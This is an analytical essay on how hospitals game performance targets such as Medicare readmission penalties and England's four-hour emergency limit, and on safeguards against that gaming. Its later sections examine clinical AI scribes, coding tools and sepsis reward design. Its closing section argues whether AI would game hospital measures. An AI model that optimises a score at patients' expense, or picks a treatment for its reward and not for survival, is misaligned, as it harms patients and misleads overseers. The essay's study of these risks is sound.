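Ody and Cutler conclude that the programme probably had a small, favourable effect. The last two figures in the table would mean that it prevented one readmission for every 100 to 300 patients. An effect nearer one in 300 seems more likely, because when Sabbatini and colleagues counted observation stays, more than half of the fall in readmissions disappeared and there was no sign that the targeted conditions had improved more than others.

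The effect could also be zero, or it could be larger than these comparisons suggest. It would be larger if hospitals responded to the penalties by planning every patient's discharge more carefully, because that would have reduced readmissions for the comparison conditions as well. Congress applied the programme to nearly all general hospitals at once, so there is no group of similar hospitals outside it to compare them with.

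Unadjusted readmission rates avoid the coding problem, and they did fall. MedPAC found that between 2010 and 2016 they fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attack, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with an average of 0.7 for conditions outside the programme. These figures still leave out observation stays.

MedPAC also corrected its readmission rate for all conditions combined. It had first reported a fall from 16.7% to 15.0%, but had missed readmissions that took place after the end of the 2016 fiscal year. The corrected rate for 2016 was 15.6%, which makes the fall about a third smaller. Unadjusted rates have changed little since 2014, while adjusted rates continued to fall until at least 2017, partly because of coding.

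MedPAC still considers the programme a success, though it says the size of the improvement is "difficult to quantify". It estimated that the decline in readmissions was saving Medicare about $1.5 billion a year by 2016. That estimate includes the whole decline, whatever the cause, so the penalties probably account for only a fraction of the saving.

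## Ways to make a hospital measure harder to game

An audit can catch a false date, but it will find nothing wrong at a hospital that keeps accurate records and meets its target by neglecting patients the target doesn't cover. Other safeguards have similar gaps, and most either cost money or weaken the pressure that made the target work.

Bevan and Hood wanted England to keep its targets, because the alternatives, such as direct orders from ministers, had well-known problems too. They wanted hospitals to be less certain about what would count, with independent checks on the data and more inspectors visiting in person. They expected these changes to reduce gaming but not end it.

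### Keeping hospitals uncertain

Bevan and Hood argue that a government almost invites gaming when it announces exactly what it will measure and how. A ministry could instead publish its procedure in advance and the details afterwards. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are working or what speed will trigger them.

Measuring performance over a randomly chosen, unannounced period would work best against hospitals that improve only while they know they are being measured. Some English hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. If the government had chosen the period at random and kept it secret until it was over, a hospital could have been sure of a good figure only by keeping the extra staff all year.

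Hospitals could also be less likely to neglect some areas of care if they didn't know in advance which measures would count. Suppose a ministry publishes 20 measures and picks five at random at the end of the year. A hospital that has neglected one of the 20 has a one in four chance of being penalised for it. But a hospital that improves on one also has only a one in four chance of a reward, so the ministry would need rewards and penalties about four times as large to create the same incentive as counting every measure. Hospitals could still neglect anything outside the 20, or falsify their data on all 20.

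The main drawback of revealing a limit late is that staff lose a clear goal. Emergency departments hired people to track waits and set up computer warnings because everyone knew the limit was four hours. They could not have done this for a limit that the ministry revealed only in the spring, and dismissing a manager for missing it would seem unfair. Bevan and Hood support the idea with analogies, not results from hospitals that had tried it.

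### Audits, surveys and visits

By one count, nearly 20 organisations oversaw English health care in addition to the main regulators and auditors, yet none of them systematically checked the data behind the star ratings. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole". They suggest filling it with a body like the Office of Performance Data that Robert Behn, an American public management scholar, had proposed.

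Checking a sample need not take many staff. Suppose an auditor compares 50 randomly chosen waits with other records at a hospital where one wait in 20 is false. The chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Doing this at 600 organisations would take 30,000 checks a year, or about 20 people's work if each check takes an hour. If only one record in 100 is false, the chance falls to about 40%. Proving that someone lied also takes far more work than finding a wrong date, as the criminal investigation at Phoenix showed.

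Audits work against falsification. They also work against improper removals from a waiting list if the auditor follows up the patients. They do little about neglect or reclassification, because the records may be accurate in those cases. Audits also need someone willing to act on them. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 18 reports failed to stop the recording of false dates.

Patient surveys can reveal some of what audits miss. Patients can report lying on a trolley in a corridor even if the hospital called it a bed, and they may count time spent waiting in an ambulance. But people misremember times, and surveys cannot reach patients who have died. A gap between official waits and patients' accounts, like the one in England in 2004–05, is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure how many records are false.

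Inspection visits can uncover problems that nobody thought to measure. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip-off from staff. They think a visit might have exposed the deaths in children's heart surgery at Bristol, where staff were distressed by what was happening. They recommend making some visits at random, which makes them harder to prepare for. Good inspections are expensive, though, and no regulator could repeat the Stafford investigation at every hospital each year.

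### Replacing the threshold with an average

In 2019 NHS England began testing whether emergency departments would do better without the four-hour limit. Fourteen trusts stopped reporting against it and instead tracked patients' average time in the department and waits of 12 hours or more from arrival. They later added the time to a first assessment and to treatment for emergencies such as strokes.

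Measuring the average waiting time instead of compliance with a four-hour target removes the reason to rush or admit a patient at three hours and fifty minutes, because each minute saved improves the average equally. Each minute after four hours also raises the average, whereas a missed four-hour target gets no worse if the patient waits longer.

Stephen Powis, NHS England's medical director, compared early results for major departments at the 14 trial trusts with those at 19 trusts that had kept the four-hour target (*Clinically-led Review of NHS Access Standards*, 2019). "Before" is the six weeks before the trial began on 22 May 2019, and "during" runs from then to 1 October.

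| | Trial trusts, before | Trial trusts, during | Other trusts, before | Other trusts, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits over 12 hours, per week | 662 | 545 | 1,268 | 1,201 |
| Share of patients admitted | 32.2% | 30.7% | 31.0% | 30.6% |
| Average time, all patients (minutes) | 222 | 228 | 219 | 219 |
| Average time, admitted patients | 315 | 312 | 310 | 308 |
| Average time, other patients | 181 | 190 | 179 | 180 |

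Very long waits fell faster at the trial trusts, and so did admissions. Patients who went home stayed nine minutes longer on average, and most of the change in waiting times came at around four hours. This is what we would expect if doctors had been admitting some patients just to stop the clock.

The trade-off looks worthwhile. Compared with the other trusts, the trial trusts avoided about one admission for every 90 patients, but waits were six or seven minutes longer per patient. That adds up to roughly ten hours of extra waiting, spread over 90 people, for each admission avoided, and an admission often lasts a day or more.

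But the trial was not randomised, and it compared a few weeks in spring with a summer. Powis himself said nobody could draw firm conclusions yet.

An average can also be gamed. Cutting ten minutes from each of 72 visits for minor injuries improves it as much as sparing one very sick patient another 12 hours on a trolley. Staff can still falsify times, or move patients to a short-stay unit where their time no longer counts.

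Another option is to publish the full distribution of waits. *Performing or not performing* compares two English hospitals that missed the four-hour limit at almost the same rate in 2014–15, for 4.7% and 4.5% of patients. At one, 20.8% of patients left in the last 20 minutes before the limit, compared with 8.6% at the other. A graph clearly shows this bunching, but not whether staff worked faster, admitted people unnecessarily or changed the recorded times.

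The same paper suggests also tracking how many patients leave within two hours, which it argues is harder to game because a few minutes either side of two hours make little difference. This is true only if nobody attaches a reward to the two-hour mark.

### Why the four-hour target survived

By 2022 the target seemed likely to be scrapped. The health secretaries Matt Hancock and Sajid Javid had both signalled support for scrapping it, and HSJ (2022) reported that NHS England had also won over the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the trusts' body NHS Providers and the patients' body Healthwatch England. But in September Thérèse Coffey, only weeks into the job of health secretary, announced that it would stay. According to HSJ's *Ministers ditch NHS England's A&E target review*, ministers wanted to regulate trusts firmly on four-hour and 12-hour waits.

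NHS England seriously weakened the case for change by not publishing the trial data. The Independent reported that this concerned the Royal College and two health think tanks, the Nuffield Trust and the King's Fund. Economists had also found that the existing target saved lives, so dropping it was risky.

Critics also thought an average would mean less to patients. The Nuffield Trust pointed out that the four-hour limit could show people the longest they should expect to wait, while a few extremely long waits can make an average unrepresentative of most patients' waits. Healthwatch polling suggests that this objection is weaker than it sounds, since only 21% of people thought they knew what the existing target was, and 70% found an average easy to understand.

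The long trial had also left hospitals without an enforced standard. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2022) complained of a "performance vacuum" and cautiously welcomed renewed scrutiny. Its president, Katherine Henderson, still thought the four-hour target was "not the right answer" in the long term, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Coffey accused of leaving NHS 'in limbo' on A&E target*.

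HSJ's *Waiting times got worse at trusts that dropped A&E target* found that patients who needed admission waited longer on average at the trial trusts than at trusts that had kept the target. NHS England's *Impact of CRS Field Testing on A&E Timeseries* (2023) shows that when the 14 trial trusts began reporting four-hour figures again in June 2023, they dealt with about 68% of patients within four hours. Including them lowered the national figure by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 before the trial. Because they treat roughly a tenth of England's emergency patients, this implies that they had gone from one or two points behind other trusts to about seven.

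Hospitals that stop working to a target will do worse on it, so the seven-point gap does not prove that patients were worse off. HSJ's finding is more worrying, because the trial was supposed to improve average waits. But admitted patients at the trial trusts were waiting slightly longer before it began, and the pandemic disrupted everything that followed. The trial probably showed that the four-hour limit causes some unnecessary admissions, but not that hospitals would keep waits down without it.

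### Counting every return to hospital

Medicare already publishes a measure that would make it pointless to relabel a readmission as an observation stay. It is called excess days in acute care, and it covers the 30 days after a patient leaves hospital. Each day of an unplanned readmission counts as one day, observation stays count by their length, rounded up to the nearest half-day, and an emergency visit that ends with the patient going home counts as half a day. Medicare then compares the total with what it would expect for similar patients:

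Excess days = actual days per 100 discharges − expected days per 100 discharges

Medicare introduced excess-days measures for heart attack and heart failure in 2017 and has since added one for pneumonia. Rules that CMS issued in July 2026 will add one for diabetes in fiscal 2029. Hospitals can lose money for failing to report this kind of data, but their excess days do not affect the readmission penalty.

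Medicare calculates the measure from bills, so it needs no new inspections, but hospitals can still game it. The measure excludes patients whose first stay was under observation. The National Quality Forum (2021), a US body that reviewed quality measures, noted that a hospital might respond to the measure by lengthening the first stay. This could be good care if the patient was not ready to leave, but otherwise it could waste a bed. Hospitals could also raise the expected number of days by coding illnesses more fully.

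Excess days are also harder to act on than readmissions. A nurse knows whether a patient came back, but the length of the second stay may depend on whether a nursing home has a free place.

Medicare may soon count more returns to hospital after outpatient care. A contractor is developing a version of the measure for outpatient hospital care and surgery centres, according to CMS (2026). That version would matter more as operations move out of the inpatient category.

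### Pairing a measure with its likely victim

A ministry can spot neglect more easily if it also measures the care most likely to suffer when hospitals pursue a target. At Bristol Eye Hospital, reporting the number of overdue follow-up appointments alongside the figure for new patients would have exposed the neglect of follow-up patients within months.

Medicare does something similar by scoring hospitals on deaths in a separate payment programme. It counts deaths within 30 days for five of the six conditions and procedures in the readmission programme. Hospitals that avoid readmissions by turning sick people away should have more deaths. The programme holds back 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to performance. Pairing the measures does not settle every dispute, including the one over heart failure deaths, but nobody could have raised that dispute without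 data on deaths.

Pairing measures also helped in the English trial. Judged by average time alone, the 14 trusts had got slightly worse, but the admission rate showed a possible benefit to patients in return.

It is hard to know which measures to pair with a target. Delayed follow-ups were an obvious risk at Bristol, but few officials designing a waiting-time target would have thought to count patients left in soiled sheets. Adding a measure for every possible harm would produce something like the star ratings, which combined about 50 kinds of target and still missed the quality of intensive care. With so many measures, staff may lose track of what matters most. Each new measure also takes time to record, and hospitals can game it too.

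### Detecting a relabelled readmission

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 heart failure patients a year after inpatient stays. In the second year, it places 30 returning patients under observation whom it would previously have readmitted. They receive the same care as if they had been readmitted, and they stay two days each, like the other observation patients. The hospital readmits 170 other patients, who stay five days on average. Another 60 make a single emergency visit and go home.

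| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients readmitted | 200 | 170 |
| Patients returning under observation | 20 | 50 |
| Readmission rate | 20% | 17% |
| Days from readmissions | 910 | 850 |
| Days from observation stays | 40 | 100 |
| Days from emergency visits | 30 | 30 |
| Total days per 100 discharges | 98 | 98 |

The readmission rate falls by three points, but the number of days does not change. If Medicare expected 90 days per 100 discharges, the hospital would have eight excess days in both years.

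A paired count of observation returns would also raise suspicion, since it rises from 2% to 5%. If that rise had an innocent cause, such as doctors observing patients they used to send home from the emergency department, total days would have gone up. A fall in readmissions, a matching rise in observation and an unchanged number of days together point to reclassification.

The other safeguards would be less likely to reveal the relabelling. An auditor would find a doctor's order and a matching bill for every observation stay. Death rates would not change, because the patients received the same care. In a survey of 300 patients, about 22% would say they had returned to a hospital bed, but with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, the official 17% would not look clearly wrong. A graph of the number of days between discharge and return would look normal unless the hospital had relabelled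 only the returns close to day 30.

None of the figures would show why the hospital did it. It might have been avoiding a penalty or following an auditor's advice on short stays. An inspector who talked to the emergency doctors would have the best chance of finding out.

### Inquiry instead of punishment

Hospitals have less reason to game a number if a bad result leads to questions rather than a fine or a dismissal. This approach suits measures such as death rates. At Stafford, death rates gave the regulator a reason to look at the wards but could not show on their own whether care was poor.

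People may game a measure even when a bad result leads only to an inquiry. Bevan and Hood discuss a statistical system for monitoring deaths among family doctors' patients. Applied to old data, it would have picked out Harold Shipman in 1988. They think that if he had known the threshold, he would have kept his murders below it, while many innocent doctors would have come under suspicion.

The stronger objection is that gentler targets would have left patients waiting longer. England's ambulance figures and comparisons between England and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland suggest that targets shorten waits much less when managers' jobs don't depend on them.

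Relaxing enforcement does not necessarily end the gaming either, and it can weaken the pressure to shorten waits. NHS England had largely stopped enforcing the four-hour target by 2022, but HSJ's *'Four-hour rush' continuing at top A&Es* (2022) found that many trusts still dealt with large numbers of patients in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. Adrian Boyle, the incoming president of the Royal College, warned that the rush could draw doctors away from sicker patients. He also said that the "managerial grip" that used to go with the target had gone.

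Penalties seem much easier to justify for waiting times than for death rates. An outsider can check the record of waiting times, and a shorter wait is usually a real benefit. But a hospital can improve its death rate by changing how it codes patients or by refusing those most likely to die.

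## Clinical AI that already works to hospital measures

Many American doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. Doctors tend to bill for more work after they get one. They see slightly more patients, and the fuller notes can justify billing a visit as more complex. The main studies did not compare the bills with recordings of the visits, so they can't show how much of the increase comes from recording care that doctors used to leave out and how much comes from overstating what happened.

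### Three ways AI can work to a measure

Developers can train a system directly to improve a measure. Researchers at Imperial College London did this with the AI Clinician, published in 2018. It learned from past patients' records to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with patient survival as the reward.

A hospital can also buy or tune a tool because it improves a measure, regardless of what the developers trained it to do. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) reports that when the scribe company Ambience Healthcare announced new funding in July 2025, it advertised that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". Companies had previously sold scribes mainly as a way to save doctors time. Another company, Doximity, now gives its scribe away, so competitors have to charge for something more than a transcript, and help with billing is an obvious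 candidate.

Finally, staff who are judged by a measure may use a tool to improve their results even if nobody designed it for that purpose. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studies Abridge, an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes, at a network of six hospitals. Abridge's developers test new versions by having clinicians compare notes without knowing which version wrote them, and the software does not learn automatically from doctors' edits, so it does not appear to be trained to raise bills. But American doctors typically earn a bonus that depends on how much work they bill for, so they have a reason to accept a draft note that supports a higher charge.

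This last route is probably the most common now, because it requires only an ordinary tool and bonus. More than 150 American health systems use Abridge, which is just one such tool. Buying tools to raise revenue also seems widespread, although an advertisement shows how a company sells its product, not why a hospital bought it. Training a system directly on a hospital measure appears to be rare outside research.

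### Scribes and clinic bills

American insurers pay for most clinic visits by level, from 1 for the simplest to 5 for the most complex. Health systems measure a doctor's work in relative value units, and higher-level visits count for more units.

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared changes in billing between 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco who started using an AI scribe and 867 who did not. The data covered 1.2 million visits from January 2023 to April 2025. Doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week than they otherwise would have, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, and insurers did not reject a larger share of their claims.

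Each visit brought in only 0.04 more units. The doctors averaged roughly ten visits a week, so higher billing per visit would add about 0.4 units a week, and extra patients would account for most of the rest. That is reassuring, but the doctors chose whether to use the scribe, and those who expected to gain from it may have started first. Holmgren and colleagues say further research needs to establish whether the extra units reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more complexity than there was).

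Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect. The network they studied gave 1,868 doctors access at different times without telling them the exact date in advance, which makes it less likely that the results depend on which doctors were keen to start. Doctors with access saw five or six more patients a month and billed for about three more visits at levels 4 and 5. The researchers estimate that these doctors' total output rose by about 20%.

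The figures in this working paper are not quite consistent. It reports an increase of about 35 units a month from an average of 226.8, which is 15%, not the 21% it states. The changes in visits appear to explain only about 21 of those 35 units. A long, complex visit is worth 2.80 units and a short, simple one 1.30, so six extra complex visits would add about 17 units, and upgrading three other visits from simple to complex would add 4.5. The rest could come from procedures or from imprecise estimates.

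Aslim and colleagues conclude that the move to higher levels reflects care that doctors really gave, because a recording captures more of the visit than a hurried doctor would write down. This is plausible, since busy doctors often leave out a patient's long-standing illnesses. But the researchers don't test this explanation, and in their results section they claim only that the shift "need not indicate upcoding". They also thank Abridge for administrative support.

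Someone could test it by comparing a sample of bills with recordings of the visits, and Dai and colleagues recommend random audits of this kind. The audits would have to be quick, because the network in Aslim's study keeps recordings for only 30 days. Doctors there left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged, which could mean that the drafts were good or that doctors were not reading them closely.

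Other evidence is weaker. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by 12 to 20 for new ones. That share might have risen at any of these systems without AI. The study had no comparison group, its period began before scribes were common, and in 2021 the billing rules changed to base a visit's level on either its length or the difficulty of the medical decisions.

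Trilliant Health, a data company, thinks fraud is unlikely because it would need a conspiracy across unrelated organisations. But hospitals wouldn't need to conspire if many of them bought tools biased in the same direction. One of the company's researchers said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that the tools' effect depends on "how they're tuned".

### Anaemia after childbirth

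Hospitals are usually paid for an inpatient stay according to the patient's main condition, and more if the record shows complications. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) looked for complications that appeared on bills without the usual treatment. They work for Blue Health Intelligence, a data company owned by the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, which have an interest in showing that hospitals overcharge.

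Their best example is anaemia caused by blood loss in childbirth. They split hospitals by whether the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis had grown by more than 30%, then compared the number of blood transfusions in the two groups.

| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia recorded, fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, fast-growing hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
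| Anaemia recorded, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The number of women losing this much blood probably did not triple. But the fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so nearly half of their increase only brought them level. Transfusion is also an imperfect check, since doctors treat milder anaemia with iron.

One insurer audited maternity records at a hospital system with an extreme increase in the diagnosis, from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the cases it checked met the accepted criteria. If those cases were typical, at most 4.7% of the system's maternity patients had the condition. That upper limit is above the 2.9% recorded in 2022, so the hospitals may have been missing real cases before they started recording false ones.

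This hospital system probably gamed its severity coding, under the definition of gaming that ignores motive. But the audit covers one outlier and was done by an insurer that pays such bills. It doesn't show that AI was responsible. Wennberg and colleagues infer a link because the increase coincided with the spread of AI tools, and they list press releases from companies and hospitals. They don't report whether the hospitals with fast increases used more AI than the others.

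The publicity made a stronger claim. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* says its staff reviewed hospitals publicly known to use AI, but a hospital's use of AI doesn't show that AI added a particular code. HFMA (2026), the hospital finance association, reported the insurers' estimate that AI-enabled coding had raised spending by $2.3 billion in three years, alongside a provider expert's reply that records had simply become more accurate. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, written for coding professionals, adds that reviewers often find this type of anaemia when they check maternity records, which not every hospital does. A hospital that started checking them could therefore see a sudden rise in recorded cases with or without AI.

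The extra diagnoses can improve a hospital's risk-adjusted death and readmission rates as well as affect its payments. A coding tool bought to increase revenue could therefore make a hospital look safer, even if nobody there intended it to.

### How insurers respond

Insurers and hospitals seem to agree in private that scribes raise the severity of what doctors bill. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that insurers, hospitals and investors had said so to her "one hundred percent". Her account is second-hand, and more severe coding could still be accurate.

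Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically paid for many level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower unless the record clearly supports the higher level. The policy saves Cigna money whether or not the original bill was honest, so Dai and colleagues want regulators to make insurers publish their criteria and allow appeals.

Fee cuts that apply to everyone also hurt clinics that don't use scribes. Suppose scribes raise the average bill from $100 to $110, and insurers respond by cutting all fees by a tenth. A clinic with a scribe now gets $99, roughly what it had before, while a clinic without one gets $90. Dai and colleagues expect something like this, and think small practices and clinics for poorer patients could lose most. Bevan and Hood thought gaming spread among English hospitals in the same way, because those that held back were at a disadvantage. A clinic without a scribe, however, can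 catch up by buying one and using it honestly.

### Sepsis alerts and the choice of a reward

Medicare scores hospitals on how many sepsis patients receive specified care on time, including blood tests and, within three hours, antibiotics. Since fiscal 2026 the score has counted in the same payment programme as deaths. Many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and a good warning should help the patient and improve the hospital's score.

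The sepsis score covers only patients who turn out to have sepsis. If an alert leads doctors to give antibiotics to someone who does not need them, the patient may suffer side effects, but the score stays the same. A hospital that chose its alert settings by the score alone would therefore tend to accept too many false alarms. This is only a prediction from the incentive, but researchers could test it by checking whether antibiotic use rose among patients without sepsis after a hospital changed its settings.

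An inaccurate alert is not evidence of gaming either. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic, a supplier of electronic records. It flagged 18% of hospital patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Epic has since revised the product. The old version's errors probably came more from poor prediction than from hospitals wanting a better score.

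The AI Clinician's training goal was closer to what patients want. The model learned from intensive care records which doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure to recommend every four hours. In training, it gained 100 points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died.

Survival is a sensible goal, but a patient may receive dozens of doses before anyone knows the outcome, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. Another group had already tried adding small rewards during treatment, for example when a patient's lactate fell. Blood lactate tends to rise when organs are short of oxygen. These rewards give quicker feedback, but researchers then have to decide how much a better blood test result is worth compared with survival.

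Suppose that 80% of patients survive with treatment A and 78% with treatment B, but B lowers lactate more and earns one extra point for it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reward for survival, penalty for death | Average score for A | Average score for B | Treatment chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 9.0 | 8.4 + 1 = 9.4 | B |
| 100 points | 60 | 56 + 1 = 57 | A |

With the smaller reward for survival, the system would choose the treatment that kills two more patients in every hundred, because its training rewarded that choice. A hospital's sepsis score would be an even riskier reward, because a patient can receive every step of treatment on time and still die.

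These early systems were trained and assessed on old records. When they recommended something doctors had rarely done, the records contained few patients from whom to judge the result, so high estimated survival rates were not evidence that the systems would save lives on a ward.

### Tools that predict readmission

Some hospitals use software trained on past readmissions to estimate each patient's risk of coming back within 30 days. A correct prediction does not lower the readmission rate unless staff act on it. They can phone high-risk patients after discharge or arrange an early appointment, which is the response that Medicare's penalties were meant to encourage. They could also use the same estimates to decide which returning patients to keep under observation.

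The prediction can also go wrong without any gaming. If developers use Medicare's definition of a readmission, the training data will count a patient who came back for two nights under observation as someone who did not come back. The software would then underestimate the risk for similar patients, who might miss extra help after discharge. Developers could avoid this by counting every return to a hospital bed.

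To judge whether a tool prevents readmissions, a hospital would also need to count patients who return for observation or emergency visits, and compare the results with those of similar patients whose staff did not have the tool. A fall in the official rate alone could come from relabelling, fuller coding of diagnoses, fewer admissions or chance.

### Paying technology companies by results

Medicare has begun paying technology companies a share of the spending they avert. Under its WISeR model, which started in six states in January 2026, the companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some nerve stimulators and skin substitutes.

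Averted spending alone is a poor measure of waste, because refusing a useless $10,000 operation averts as much spending as refusing one the patient needed. As a safeguard, WISeR requires a clinician to make the final decision to refuse, but that clinician may work for the company that gains from the refusal. A useful check would be to follow patients whose requests were refused and count how many later won on appeal, had the treatment anyway or became sicker.

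Medicare's ACCESS model, designed to start in July 2026 and run for ten years, pays organisations that use technology to manage long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. To earn the full payment, they must show that enough of their patients have reached goals such as lower blood pressure. These goals are closer to what patients need than a count of appointments or video calls, and organisations can choose how to meet them.

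Regression to the mean could make a company's results look better than they are, because patients who join after an unusually high blood pressure reading tend to have a lower one next time. A company could exploit this by enrolling people when their readings are unusually high, but it could also benefit by accident. Taking several readings before enrolment would reduce the problem.

Payment by results also gives a company reason to prefer patients who are likely to reach the goal. This incentive and the risk of wrongful refusals under WISeR both follow from the payment rules, and neither means that anyone has gamed the models. Only data on individual patients could show whether companies act on these incentives.

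### Software for checking waiting lists

In England, hospitals can use software to find waiting-list entries that may be wrong. NHS England names two such tools: LUNA, which checks data quality, and a product on the Federated Data Platform, a national system that combines hospital records. It calls them digital tools and does not say that either uses AI. Either way, validation payments and the 18-week standard give hospitals a reason to want software that finds more entries to remove.

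The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* explains that the benefits NHS England publishes for the platform's waiting-list product are counts of staff actions, such as the number of records reviewed. These counts do not show whether the product finds the right records, because a review is counted whether the patient stays on the list, is correctly removed or loses a place they still need.

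For other products on the platform, NHS England compares hospitals' performance before and after they adopted the software. In June 2026 it added a note that these comparisons cannot show cause and effect. The regulator welcomed the note but wanted clearer public statements, and NHS England agreed to label such figures properly. NHS England has commissioned an independent evaluation from Imperial College, but it will start with two other products, so results for the waiting-list tool may take longer.

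One of those two, a discharge-planning tool called OPTICA, shows why the distinction matters. NHS England claimed on its website that discharges had improved at trusts using it. In *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking*, a July 2026 letter to the regulator, Dixon said the foundation could find no measurable improvement in discharge performance at those trusts. Dixon accepted that staff may still find the tool useful.

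NHS England could test list-checking software the same way as paid removals, by comparing re-referral rates for patients the software flagged and patients staff removed without it. Until then, it is reasonable to suspect that the software could speed up improper removals, but nobody has shown that it has.

### The 29% fall in a phone queue

In July 2026 NHS England announced in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* that an AI tool had cut "the number of people queuing on the phone" at a GP practice in Sussex by 29%. Patients describe their problem to the tool in the NHS App, and it directs them to a service or passes the details to a clinician. NHS England said the trial had helped to end the morning rush for appointments while keeping patients as satisfied as before. Pulse Today, a news site for GPs, noted that NHS England had published no further details.

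After the newsletter *Trust the Evidence* complained to the statistics regulator, NHS England released supporting data on 4 September. According to the newsletter's *The 29% AI miracle statistic*, the data showed a substantial fall in the number of calls entering the queue, not the number of people waiting. The two can differ because a patient who rings six times adds six calls. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) had described the figure more accurately as a fall in "phone queue volumes".

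The newsletter also argues that the denominator changed before calls reached the queue. Suppose a practice gets 10,000 calls a month, all of which join the queue, and then adds an automated menu that sends 2,900 of the callers to a recorded message or a web form. The queue now receives 7,100 calls, a fall of 29%. If NHS England looked only at the queue, it would count this as a success, even if the other 2,900 callers got no help and everyone still in the queue waited as long as before. To know whether patients were better off, it would need to follow all 10,000 calls.

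It is also unclear how much of the change came from AI. According to the newsletter, the practice was already using AI to manage calls before NHS England's baseline period, and other parts of the phone service changed at about the same time. The released calculation gives a fall of about 27.5%, not 29%, though that difference matters much less than what the figure counts.

The complainants say the regulator upheld the substance of both their complaints. It asked NHS England to explain which change the figure was meant to measure, how it had allowed for changes in the calls reaching the queue, and what evidence supported the claims about the morning rush and patient satisfaction. Even by their account, the regulator did not find that anyone had manipulated the data.

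The practice may well have improved its service. Patients can send a request from the app at any hour instead of ringing at eight in the morning, and one of the practice's doctors said the tool had saved staff time. But the evidence comes from one practice, and NHS England plans to offer the tool to more than 200,000 patients within a year and to every user of the app by April 2028. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* points out that a new medicine would first need regulatory approval and an independent assessment.

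## Whether AI would game hospital measures: the argument premise by premise

The evidence from scribes, coding tools and phone systems does not yet show AI gaming a hospital measure. The case for expecting it to do so rests on four premises:

1. Hospital measures leave out much of what matters to patients.
2. When jobs or money depend on a measure, some of the improvement comes from the gap between the measure and good care.
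3. AI pushes harder on a measure than staff do, or finds cheaper ways to improve it.
4. The human checks that limited gaming weaken when software does the work.

If all four premises hold, clinical AI that developers train on these measures, or that hospitals choose using them, will raise scores more than it improves care. Such a tool could still help patients. For example, software that cut the recorded readmission rate by three percentage points but spared only one patient in 100 a return to hospital might still be worth buying.

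*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argued that AI worsens the risks of optimizing metrics. Most of the evidence on how current AI systems behave when a score is at stake comes from 2025 and 2026.

### What the measures leave out

Evidence from hospitals strongly supports the first premise. England's star ratings did not reflect the quality of intensive care, and Medicare's readmission rate does not count patients who return and are placed under observation.

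Adding health outcomes to a score may not solve the problem. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hospital whose teams earn bonuses from a combined score, which rises with patients' health and falls with waiting, refused patients and cost. A team that takes on complex cases may do a lot of good but lose points for time and expense. Under some combinations of incentives, teams' scores and their patients' true outcomes moved in opposite directions.

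AI could narrow this gap by measuring care that was previously too expensive to measure. At Stafford, software could have read every complaint and nursing note and counted the missed meals.

This is a serious reply to the premise, but software can only count what somebody wrote down. A nurse with too many patients may not record a meal she had no time to help with. If the hospital rewarded wards for a low count, staff would have a reason to write fewer such notes. The count would probably be most useful as a prompt for an inspector to visit the ward.

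### Choosing the highest score

A high score can overstate the true benefit even if nobody games anything. Suppose a hospital tests several versions of a discharge-planning program and keeps the one with the largest fall in readmissions. The versions' true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of one readmission prevented per 100 patients. Each test result also contains a random error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a version's true effect is:

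True effect = measured effect × true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

Here the two variances are equal, so the true effect is on average half the measured one.

| Versions tested | Winner's measured effect, per 100 patients | Winner's true effect, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The version with the highest score wins partly because it is better and partly because it was lucky, so its score overstates how well it works. Testing more versions increases the overstatement but also finds a better program, so patients still benefit.

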